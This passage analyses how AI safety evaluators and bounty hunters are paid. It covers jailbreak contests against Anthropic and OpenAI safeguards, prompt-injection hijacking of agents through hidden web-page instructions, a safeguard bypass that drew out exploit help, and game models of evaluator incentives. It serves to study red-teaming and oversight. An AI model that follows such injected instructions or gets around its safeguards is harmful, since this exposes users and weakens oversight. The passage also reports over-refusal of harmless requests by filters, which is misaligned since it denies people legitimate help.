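People also reported serious flaws without a reward. In October 2026, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl's next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities. The maintainers rated one of them high severity, a rating they had given only twice since 2021. By then their main difficulty was the number of good reports. They had refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to rest and catch up on other work.

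If AI makes flaws easy to find, a buyer gets more from paying people to check and fix them than from paying people to find more. The Internet Bug Bounty had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to work on fixing them. It paused new submissions in 2026, and HackerOne said AI-assisted research had changed the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

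Google's open-source bounty, one of the two comparison programmes in the study of Google's rewards, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, and promised an update in early 2027. Intel has suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, but had not confirmed that AI-written reports were the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop*.

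Triage may be even harder for AI safety findings than for software vulnerabilities. A software engineer can test a reported vulnerability on a copy of the program. But a biologist with the right expertise has to judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make a pathogen, and there are few such biologists.

### Deposits, caps and other barriers

Bounty platforms have responded to the surge in reports by making them harder to submit. Oyama and colleagues describe many of the new rules. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a reward, and Code4rena bases its limits on each person's record. Cantina requires a deposit with every report. It keeps the deposit if the report is spam and returns it if the reporter made an honest mistake. Bugcrowd, whose queue grew by 334% in three weeks, permanently bans people who submit low-effort reports in bulk.

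Some programmes have gone further. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of each flaw, and Node.js has blocked submissions from researchers with no track record. The Node.js rule would exclude talented newcomers like those Google's higher rewards attracted.

A small deposit can deter a spammer without costing a good researcher much. Suppose each of a spammer's reports has a 1% chance of earning $1,000 and costs nothing to write. Each report earns $10 on average, so spamming becomes unprofitable if the platform requires an $11 deposit and keeps it when it rejects a report. A researcher whose reports are right half the time would earn an average of $500 per report and lose an average of $5.50 in deposits.

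In practice, deposits cause other problems. Stenberg decided against an entry fee for curl because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would deter some people with real findings. A reviewer may also mistake an honest report for spam.

Platforms are also building AI tools to filter submissions, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, warned against rejecting reports just because AI wrote them, since their quality had been rising. Curl's experience supports her view, because a rule against AI-written reports would have protected its maintainers in 2025 but blocked most of their real findings in 2026.

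Oyama and colleagues modeled when such barriers help the company that offers the bounty. In the model, the company posts a reward, and expert researchers join until the expected gain from joining only just outweighs the burden of the platform's rules. They then race attackers to find the same severe flaws. Attackers never submit reports, so the rules do not slow them down.

Under stricter rules, fewer researchers take part, so attackers find more of the flaws first and do more damage. But the company also receives fewer reports and spends less on triage.

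In the model's main example, stricter rules shrink the group of researchers from about 26 to 9. The company's total costs rise by about 9% if there is no triage burden and fall by about 6% if the burden is 0.4 (in the model's own units). Stricter rules lower total costs only when the triage burden is above about 0.21. This threshold rises with the damage a successful attack does, from 0.12 if an attack costs the company 10 units to 0.85 if it costs 100.

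A platform could easily miss the harm, because with fewer rivals each remaining researcher wins more often, and average earnings rise even as the group finds less. The company might do better to adjust its bounty. In the main example, a company that resets its bounty whenever the rules change never gains from stricter rules, because it can reduce the number of reports itself by offering a smaller bounty.

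Oyama and colleagues acknowledge an important gap in their model, which assumes that every report comes from a genuine researcher's search and costs the same to check. It therefore leaves out the main purpose of the rules, keeping out people who send junk. Its numbers are illustrative, and in reality attackers and researchers often look for different flaws. The model is a good argument for filtering out bad reports precisely instead of discouraging everyone, but a particular company cannot use it to determine whether a deposit or a cap would be worthwhile.

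Oyama and colleagues offer a check that a company can run on its own records to see whether a rule such as a deposit helped. The company multiplies the drop in valid severe reports by the cost of a successful attack. If the rule saved more than that on triage and bounties, it helped. Suppose a deposit saves $300,000 a year and the company receives two fewer valid reports of severe flaws. If an attack would cost $100,000, the deposit was worth it, since two attacks would cost $200,000. If an attack would cost $5 million, the check is inconclusive, because attackers might never find those two flaws. For an AI developer worried about catastrophic misuse, the check would nearly always be inconclusive.

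### Medicare's recovery auditors

Paying for findings is easier to arrange when mistakes are common and have an obvious monetary value. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, hires private contractors to find payments it should not have made. The contractors keep a share of what they recover, originally between 9% and 12.5%. They also earn a fee for finding underpayments, and must return their fee if a hospital successfully appeals.

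Maggie Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* (2024) studied these audits, focusing on whether hospital stays had been medically necessary. Shi estimated that each dollar Medicare spent on monitoring saved the government $24 to $29. She found no evidence that the audits harmed the health of affected patients. But hospitals' administrative costs rose, partly because they invested in technology to assess whether care was necessary.

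Most of the savings came from unnecessary care that hospitals stopped providing, rather than from payments that Medicare reclaimed. The auditors' fee depended on the money they recovered, so they earned nothing for deterring unnecessary care. They would also have had less to find as hospitals made fewer mistakes, just as evaluators in the worked example earn less from a given bounty as models become safer. How AI developers respond to evaluators' pay is a separate question.

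Medicare's scheme would be hard to copy for AI. An improper payment has a dollar value, so the auditor can be paid a share of it, but a dangerous ability found before release has no such value. A buyer of AI evaluations could still borrow the rule on appeals and require the evaluator to return its reward when an independent expert rejects a finding. The evaluator would then have less reason to submit doubtful findings.

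### Why accountants ban contingent fees

Financial auditors work under the opposite rule. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants forbids its members to audit a client's accounts for a contingent fee, one that depends on the auditor's findings or the result of the work. American securities regulators impose a similar ban on the auditors of listed companies.

The ban rules out a bonus for discovering errors as well as a fee that the client pays only for a clean opinion. Investors rely on the auditor's opinion and usually cannot check it themselves, so the auditor should have no financial stake in its conclusion. An auditor that earned $1 million for reporting a serious error would be tempted to treat doubtful accounting as an error, just as one that feared losing its client would be tempted to overlook it. In the worked example, adding a $1 million bounty to the $80,000 fee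 would break this rule.

Medicare's contractors, by contrast, make specific claims against hospitals, which can contest each one. They do not certify to the public that a hospital's bills are correct. A company can likewise reproduce a flaw before paying a bug hunter for it. Paying for findings is therefore reasonable when someone can check each finding, but risky when readers have to trust the evaluator's overall judgement.

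AI evaluators often produce individual attacks that a developer can repeat and also judge how dangerous a model is as a whole. A bounty suits the search for attacks, while the bans on contingent pay at OpenAI and SecureBio suit the overall judgement. A buyer can use both kinds of payment if it follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice and gives the two jobs to different people.

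## What have bounties for AI flaws produced?

AI developers pay bounties mainly for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The best-known prizes are for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on a wide range of harmful requests. Developers have been more willing to publish the prizes than the results.

### Anthropic's contests

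The best-documented contests tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, AI filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two of these contests. In the first, Anthropic gave invited participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded.

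That prototype also refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. A model that refused everything would withstand any jailbreak contest, so an unclaimed prize means little unless the organiser also reports how often the system refuses ordinary requests. Anthropic reported that an improved version's refusal rate on such requests was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

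The second contest was open to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and used eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with the model, which took about 3,700 hours. For five days nobody got past all eight questions, but four entrants did on the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline. It had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid the four a total of $55,000, including money for two who had not qualified.

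Anthropic has since raised its top reward twice. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 to invited researchers who could break classifiers it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a test version of Anthropic's latest model and safeguards.

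Anthropic also ran a bounty before it released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, in June 2026. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. After the launch, Anthropic opened another programme for jailbreaks that unlock the model's hacking abilities.

### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI has run similar contests on biology. The first, for ChatGPT Agent, offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept these prizes. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and dropped the fixed $10,000 prize, leaving awards for partial success to OpenAI's discretion.

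In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Its announcement does not say how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI raised the prize because nobody had claimed it, because it wanted more skilled applicants or because newer models were more dangerous.

OpenAI's earlier bounty rules offered no money for most problems with model behaviour. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty that pays for reports of some of these problems, such as attacks that hijack an AI agent and make it leak a user's data. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to its private contests. The top reward is $7,500, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* on the news aggregator Briefly.

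Ordinary software vulnerabilities can earn researchers far more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reported that OpenAI raised the maximum for these to $172,000, including bonuses, in November 2026. If Briefly's figure is right, a researcher who could find either kind of flaw has a strong financial reason to ignore the safety bounty.

When OpenAI raised its bounties in November, it applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for and topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. This rule is useful for any programme that plans to raise its rewards, because researchers who expect a similar top-up will have less reason to hold a finding back until the increase.

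### Google and Gray Swan

Google's vulnerability programme for AI also separates attacks on a product from objectionable answers. *FLARE-AI* found that Google recognises four kinds of attack made through prompts but accepts only three in the programme. Google sends reports of forbidden content to other channels.

Gray Swan, a security company, runs contests in which participants attack models from several developers. In the first contest, in September 2024, participants broke every company's models. They broke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took them many hours, but they usually succeeded within about a day. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, gave this account in an interview for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

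Gray Swan's largest contest began in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as a web page. A human had to supervise each agent under test, and Gray Swan barred anyone who ignored an agent that misbehaved. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but Fredrikson said hijacking agents requires much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are now able and willing to attempt it.

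### When does a flaw count?

A software vulnerability usually works every time under the right conditions, but a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Organisers therefore have to decide how often an attack must succeed before they pay for it. OpenAI's safety bounty pays for attacks that hijack an agent only if they work at least 50% of the time.

The 50% success threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes attacks that could do a lot of harm. If 1,000 agents read a web page containing an attack that works 10% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 100 of them, yet the attack would not qualify for a bounty. The rule would better reflect the danger if it weighed the success rate against the cost of each attempt and the harm the attack could do.

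The reviewer also has to estimate the success rate. If a reviewer tries an attack ten times and accepts it if at least five attempts succeed, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will be accepted 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will be rejected 17% of the time. With 100 attempts and the same 50% threshold, the 40% attack would be accepted only about 3% of the time, but the reviewer would have ten times as many runs to pay for and check.

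Someone must then decide whether an answer is harmful enough. In its public contest, Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to judge whether each answer shared enough detail with one from a model without safeguards. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for one question. Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. Most affected contestants submitted again, and Anthropic regraded the answers of two who had fallen one question short.

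### One universal attack or many small failures

Requiring one technique to work on every question strongly affects which attacks qualify. A technique that gets a full answer to each question 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get full answers to all ten questions in a single run only 11% of the time, and to all five on a shorter list 33% of the time. OpenAI's shorter list for GPT-5.5 may therefore have made its prize easier to win, unless the remaining questions were harder.

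The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that a universal jailbreak was the only goal of Anthropic's first contest. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. A contestant who used a separate prompt for each of the ten questions would get the same forbidden answers as someone with a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's 2025 rules offered $10,000 for this, but Anthropic's first contest did not count it as a success.

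Universal jailbreaks deserve the largest prize. Someone building a weapon needs help with many steps, and a technique that works on all of them saves the person from having to defeat the safeguards again for each one. But a narrow failure could also be serious if the safeguards block nine steps that any textbook explains and miss the one that stops most people. Paying a smaller, published amount for each difficult question would encourage researchers to report such failures.

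### Disputes over severity

Judgements of a flaw's severity can differ widely, as they did after the release of Fable 5. An online jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had broken the model shortly after its release. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak must get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. The company said that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

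0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, said eleven jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 on the model's first day. 0DIN sells security services, so it has an interest in reporting a high count. But the count doesn't necessarily contradict the bounty's result of no universal jailbreak, because each of the eleven may have worked on only a few forbidden requests.

The most consequential dispute began with a report from researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the American government imposed export controls on it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

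Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classed the finding as minor. Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had an interest in a low rating, but outsiders with access to the other models could repeat its comparison.

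A contest that paid only for universal jailbreaks would have paid nothing for a finding that took the model off the market for more than two weeks. A developer relying on such a contest may therefore learn little about the failures that will alarm a government, though the model's withdrawal doesn't prove that the finding was dangerous.

To reduce disagreements of this kind, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It combines scores for four things:

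- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find out about it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores. The developer may raise the calculated rating but not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would rate as severe, but the same behaviour today would get the lowest rating because every security scanner detects the flaw. Rating findings this way is sensible for judging danger, but it makes rewards harder to predict. The finder may not know what other models can do, and a rival developer's new release could suddenly make the finding worthless.

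If a bounty used the fourth score to set rewards, a researcher could earn more by leaking a technique before reporting it. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score, while one that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets zero. Rewards should not depend on this score, even though the developer needs it to decide how quickly to respond.

### What an unclaimed prize proves

An unclaimed prize, like a report of no flaws, is stronger evidence of safety when participants were likely to find a flaw and claim the money if one existed. The hours they spent give a first estimate of that likelihood. Assuming that participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the table gives the highest rate consistent with each of Anthropic's results at the 95% confidence level.

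| Contest | Hours | Universal jailbreaks found | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contest, invited participants | 3,000 | 0 | One per 1,000 hours |
| Public contest, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| Bounty before the release of Fable 5 | 1,000 | 0 | One per 330 hours |

The public contest sets a tighter limit on how often universal jailbreaks turn up than the Fable 5 bounty does, even though somebody won the contest and nobody won the bounty. If universal jailbreaks turned up once every 3,700 hours on average, a 1,000-hour contest would have a 76% chance of finding none, and a 3,000-hour contest would have a 44% chance. So neither unclaimed prize shows that its system was safer than the one somebody broke.

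Assuming a constant rate makes short contests seem more likely to find flaws than they are. All four entrants who finished the public contest did so in its last two days, so if it had ended after five days, Anthropic would have had another clean result. Contestants may have needed that long to learn how the safeguards behaved. The cash prizes, which Anthropic announced on the third day, may also have attracted more effort.

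How the hours were divided also matters. In the first contest, 183 people averaged about 16 hours each. Six people working full time for three months would put in about the same total. The larger group would try a wider variety of ideas, but the small team could build tools and follow a difficult idea for weeks. That is relevant because a determined attacker may also have much more than 16 hours.

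Skill is harder to measure than time, but organisers can check it by including several models in a contest. Gray Swan's contestants broke some models in minutes but needed many hours for others, and their quick successes showed that they were skilled. An organiser with only one model could include an older, weaker version for comparison. If nobody broke that version either, the unclaimed prize would be stronger evidence that the contestants lacked skill than that the safeguards worked.

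The prize must also be large enough to attract people who could win it. A single $15,000 reward spread over the 3,000 hours of the first contest comes to $5 an hour. At $200 an hour, the rate in the earlier examples, OpenAI's $50,000 pays for 250 hours of work by a researcher who is certain to succeed. Many participants must have had other motives, such as curiosity, reputation or concern about the risks. Such people can be very good, but the organiser cannot assume that the people with the most relevant skills took part.

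Even someone who finds a flaw might not claim the prize. Anthropic expects criminals who could profit from cyberattacks to try to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and a jailbreak may be worth more to them than any bounty. In the first worked example, a clean report from a careful evaluator reduced the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 9%. If a contest is just as likely to uncover a flaw, but half of those who find one sell it or keep it secret, an unclaimed prize reduces the chance from 20% to only about 15%.

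### Secrecy and invitations

Participants in Anthropic's continuing programme sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but need permission to reveal any jailbreak they find there, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may keep, share and publish the data they submit indefinitely. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for its GPT-5.5 bounty covered prompts, outputs, findings and communications, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026).

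There is a good case for some secrecy, because publishing a working jailbreak for biological questions could help someone do harm, and the questions themselves reveal what experts consider most important to hide. But permanent secrecy about repaired flaws also protects the developer from embarrassment. It makes the prize less valuable to researchers whose living depends on their reputation, because they can't show anyone their best work.

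Secrecy can also leave other companies exposed to the same flaw. Some jailbreaks work on models from several developers, and *FLARE-AI* found that organisations receiving reports do not share them by default. The finder has to warn each company separately, but Anthropic's terms forbid this without its consent. A better agreement would let researchers warn other affected developers and a government institute immediately, and publish at least a general description after a fixed period.

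Most contests with large prizes for jailbreaks require an application or an invitation. Anthropic said it limited entry to its 2025 bounty so it could give participants timely feedback. Vetting also keeps dangerous questions away from people who might misuse the answers, and spares reviewers much of the AI-written junk reports that have overwhelmed open bounties.

But the developer then chooses who tests its safeguards, and it might reject a persistent critic or fail to recognise talent in someone like the lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan has a sensible compromise. Anyone can enter its public contests, which use models with safeguards on, and the best performers can earn invitations to more sensitive work. Some of its private contests use models without safeguards, and their participants undergo vetting and sign non-disclosure agreements.

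### The developer as judge

In most of these programmes, the company whose model is under attack decides whether the attack succeeded. Under its current terms, Anthropic decides at its "sole criteria and discretion," using an internal scoring guide that contestants cannot see. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised this kind of arrangement more generally at a 2024 workshop. She said companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves," according to the blog Freedom to Tinker.

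The developer has advantages as a judge. It can compare an answer with what the model would say without safeguards, check its logs to see which model produced the answer, and keep the correct answers to dangerous questions secret. If contestants had a complete scoring guide, they and anyone they shared it with would learn which details matter most.

Still, a developer that accepts a bounty claim has to pay the claimant and can no longer say that nobody has broken its safeguards. The money is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, but being able to say that its safeguards are unbroken can help it justify a launch. Anthropic paid contestants who had not met its criteria, which suggests that it was not trying to save money. The payments don't show whether it drew the line between universal and borderline jailbreaks in the right place.

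An independent judge could settle such questions without making the answers public. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a system for disclosing AI flaws that includes a process for resolving disputes. A developer could start by letting an outside biologist or a government institute review a random sample of rejected claims. The developer could also publish how many claims it received and accepted, and how far the best unsuccessful attempt got.

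### Which questions suit a bounty?

Bounties work best for failures that an outsider can demonstrate and a reviewer can reproduce, such as a jailbreak or a hijacked agent. The finder needs no access to the company's records, and a single good example can prove that the failure exists.

Bounties are a poor way to measure dangerous capabilities because they pay nothing for a finding that a model helps very little. Measuring them also often requires a version of the model without safeguards, which a developer can't safely offer to the public. A prize for proving that a model can help make a pathogen might encourage someone to try making one in a laboratory.

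Deceptive tendencies are difficult for a different reason. Anyone can ask a model to play a liar and submit the transcript, but it matters more how often the model deceives people without such encouragement, especially when it believes nobody is watching. Measuring this takes many runs under controlled conditions, and often access to training records. For reports outside its safety bounty's listed categories, OpenAI also looks for problems with a specific fix, and a general tendency to deceive is unlikely to have one.

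Bounty hunters mostly cannot detect weak company procedures. Someone attacking a released model cannot tell whether staff skipped a required test, ignored a warning or let an unreleased model run without supervision. To find out, an evaluator needs internal documents and employees who are free to talk.

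## How do developers respond to the way evaluators are paid?

The calculations so far held the chance of a serious flaw at 20%, however hard the evaluator worked. But a developer has more reason to fix problems beforehand if it expects a thorough search than if it expects a superficial one.

Suppose a developer takes more care when it faces a careful evaluator, so that its models have a 5% chance of containing a flaw, compared with 40% when it faces a careless one. If the careful evaluator detects 60% of flaws and the careless one detects 10%, the careful evaluator will find a flaw in 3% of models and the careless one in 4%. A bounty for finding a flaw, whatever its size, would therefore pay the careless evaluator more on average.

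Most of the benefit of careful evaluation in this example comes from preventing flaws, but evaluators can't claim a bounty for a flaw they prevented. Medicare's auditors similarly earned nothing for deterring unnecessary care.

### A game between evaluators and developers

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem as a game in which a government requires every developer to use a private evaluator. The government pays the evaluators but cannot tell good ones from poor ones. A good evaluator catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, and a poor one never does. Before any government payment, an evaluator loses 1 unit by doing good work and breaks even by doing poor work.

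Developers race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. Each developer sees how good its evaluator is and can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the evaluator is good. In the main example, skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but gives it a 60% chance of a disaster that makes it lose the prize. An unsafe developer that gets caught must slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

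In the paper's model, the evaluator's quality affects whether developers choose safety. Two safe developers can each expect 49 units, because each spends 1 on safety and has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100. Under a poor evaluator, two unsafe developers can expect only 30 each, but a safe developer with an unsafe rival loses the race and ends up at minus 1, so developers that fear being overtaken skip safety. Under a good evaluator, a developer with an unsafe rival can expect 39 if it is safe and about 25 if it is not, so safety is the better choice.

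At this speed advantage, when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, developers tend to skip safety precautions even though they would be better off if everyone took them. Bova and colleagues call this range the "dilemma zone".

### A bounty or a payment that the government can take back

The government in the model can pay evaluators in two ways. It can offer a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch, which the paper calls an adversarial incentive. Or it can pay every evaluator and claw back the money if it discovers that the evaluator missed an unsafe developer, which the paper calls a vigilant incentive. The table gives each evaluator's average profit when the payment is 1.2 units.

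| How developers behave | Bounty, good evaluator | Bounty, poor evaluator | Clawback, good evaluator | Clawback, poor evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good evaluator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because developers in the dilemma zone do best by adjusting their behaviour to their evaluator. Under the bounty, a good evaluator deters unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent on quality. A poor evaluator also catches nobody but has spent nothing, so evaluators stop investing in quality. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a good evaluator with only safe clients never collects it.

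Under the clawback, a good evaluator keeps its payment of 1.2 and spends 1 on quality, which leaves it with 0.2. A poor evaluator fails to identify its unsafe clients, returns the money and ends up with nothing, so evaluators still do better by investing in quality.

If developers are unsafe whatever the evaluator does, a good evaluator collects the bounty 60% of the time and earns 0.72 on average, which is less than the cost of a high-quality evaluation. A bounty above about 1.67 would attract good evaluators to such a market, but they would lose that income as soon as developers began to respond. Bova and colleagues accept that bounties have some appeal in the short run where unsafe behaviour is widespread.

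The clawback also has to be large enough. If developers are safe under good evaluators and unsafe under poor ones, an evaluator prefers to be good when

r_h + g > r_l + g × p_l²

where g is the payment, r_h and r_l are the profits of good and poor evaluators without it, and p_l is the poor evaluator's detection rate. The rate is squared, apparently because an evaluator has to catch both unsafe developers in a race to keep its money. Rearranging gives

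g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

With the paper's numbers, the payment must exceed 1, which is the extra cost of quality. If poor evaluators caught half of unsafe developers, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, because those evaluators would sometimes keep the money too.

### What the simulations found

Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 evaluators and 50 developers that tended to copy their more successful peers and occasionally tried something new. Under the bounty, no evaluator invested in quality in the long run, and developers in the dilemma zone stayed as unsafe as they would have been with no evaluators. Under the clawback, many evaluators invested in quality and unsafe behaviour fell.

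It did not disappear, and the first row of the table helps explain why. When developers are safe out of habit, a poor evaluator keeps the whole 1.2, while a good one keeps only 0.2. Evaluators then start to spend less on quality, and some developers become unsafe again. A clawback punishes carelessness only when it has consequences, so it gives evaluators little reason to stay careful while developers are behaving safely.

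The paper also tested a mixture of the two schemes. Paying 20% of the money as bounties destabilised the system, but paying 10% that way only weakened it slightly. This may be because a 20% share reduces the clawback from 1.2 to 0.96, which is too little to cover the cost of quality, while a 10% share leaves 1.08, which is just enough. The result is a reason not to fund bounties by shrinking the clawback, but it doesn't show that adding a bounty to an adequate clawback would do harm.

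Good evaluators can also slow developers down when taking the risk would be better for society under the model's assumptions, which Bova and colleagues call overregulation. It gets worse if the government pays too much, because evaluators then keep investing even where they deter nobody. A detection rate of about 60% worked best, since a higher rate deterred too many risks that were worth taking under those assumptions. A government regulator with the same detection rate eliminated unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but caused far more overregulation outside it.

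These findings depend heavily on whose losses are counted. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it. For example, the paper considers language models with a disaster risk of around 50% and a fourfold speed advantage from skipping safety, and concludes that evaluators would mainly cause overregulation. Under the model's rule, safety is worth the delay here only if the risk exceeds 75%. People outside the company would be very unlikely to accept a 50% chance of disaster to get a product sooner.

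Bova and colleagues recognise this and add harm to others in a separate version, which is the better guide to catastrophic risks. When that harm is 20% as large as the benefits of getting the technology early, evaluators improve welfare much more than in the version without it. Once the harm is large enough, overregulation stops being an important concern.

With 10 developers instead of 50, developers behaved more erratically and paying evaluators did less good. This is a serious limitation for frontier AI, which only a handful of companies build. Reducing the evaluators to 10 made no difference, but the model leaves out competition between evaluators, so it cannot capture audit shopping.

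### If developers cannot judge their evaluator

In the theoretical model, developers can see how good each evaluator is, but the government cannot. This is partly realistic, because developers can often read the logs of an evaluator's queries and know how many people the evaluator sent. But they make many safety decisions during training, perhaps months before they know who will test their AI system or how well.

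The public knows less than developers or evaluators do. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) cites an earlier finding that safe development required users to base their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were. That earlier work did not explain how users would learn whether regulators were effective.

Bounties work better when developers have to guess whether an evaluator has invested in quality. Suppose a good evaluator still spends 1 unit on quality and catches 60% of unsafe developers. With a bounty of 5, the expected payment covers that spending once a third of developers are unsafe, because 0.6 × 1/3 × 5 = 1. With a bounty of 10, it does so once a sixth are unsafe. A larger bounty therefore reduces unsafe behaviour but never eliminates it, because good evaluators can recover their spending only if some developers are unsafe.

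Research on policing has found similar limits. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) studies a game in which an inspector moves first and potential offenders respond, the same order as in the Bova model. Giving the inspector stronger incentives to enforce the law led to more violations.

*Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) models an authority that relies on a paid inspector. Suppose there are 100 potential offenders, and each percentage point of detection probability deters one of them. At a detection probability of 50%, there are 50 offences and the inspector catches 25. At 80%, there are 20 and the inspector catches 16. Catches peak at 50%, so an inspector paid per catch would never choose to go higher, whatever the reward. Another version of the paper concludes more generally that an authority with unlimited money may still be unable to buy intensive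 monitoring, which keeps the crime rate from falling below a certain level.

Some economists are less pessimistic about rewards. In a classic 1974 paper on law enforcement, Gary Becker and George Stigler preferred rewarding success to penalising weak enforcement. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) concluded that the right balance between the two minimises theft. It also found that stronger penalties for wrongful arrests, the police equivalent of false alarms, protected innocent people but allowed more crime, while weaker penalties led to poorer investigations.

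The Bova model leaves out false alarms, which makes the clawback look better than it should. An evaluator that loses money only when it misses a flaw can protect itself by reporting every doubtful result as a danger. A workable clawback would also need a penalty for false alarms, like Medicare's rule on successful appeals.

Bova and colleagues expect bounties to cause trouble if a regulator starts to punish companies for what bounty hunters find. They do not object to ordinary bug bounties, which a company offers voluntarily and which usually cost it little more than the reward and the repair. But a single finding can become expensive, as shown by the export controls on Fable 5, which followed a report by outside researchers.

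An evaluator's reputation can have the same effect as a formal bounty. If donors and clients admire evaluators mainly for exposing unsafe companies, an evaluator whose clients have become safe will look unproductive. Bova and colleagues recommend rewarding truthfulness instead.

### How much a clawback must put at stake

In the worked example, the chance of a flaw is fixed at 20%. A careless evaluator misses a flaw in 18% of evaluations and a careful one in 8%, but careful work costs $100,000 more. To make that 10-percentage-point reduction worth the extra cost, the evaluator must stand to lose $1 million for each missed flaw if all of them come to light, or $2 million for each one that surfaces if only half do.

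The table compares this with the earlier case in which the developer adjusts its own care.

| | Chance of a flaw fixed at 20% | Chance of a flaw 5% with a careful evaluator, 40% with a careless one |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found per 100 evaluations (careful / careless) | 12 / 2 | 3 / 4 |
| Flaws missed per 100 evaluations (careful / careless) | 8 / 18 | 2 / 36 |
| Smallest bounty that makes careful work pay | $1 million | None |
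| Smallest clawback if every missed flaw surfaces | $1 million | $294,000 |
| Smallest clawback if half surface | $2 million | $588,000 |

A clawback is cheaper than a bounty only if the developer responds to the evaluator, because that response makes careless evaluators much more likely to miss something. A buyer should therefore check whether developers do respond before relying on the lower cost figures for clawbacks.

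Few evaluators could afford the larger penalties. If an evaluator can lose only its fee, the fee has to be $1 million. This is an expensive way to get careful work, because a careful evaluator would keep the fee 92% of the time and make an average profit of $720,000 per evaluation after $200,000 of staff costs.

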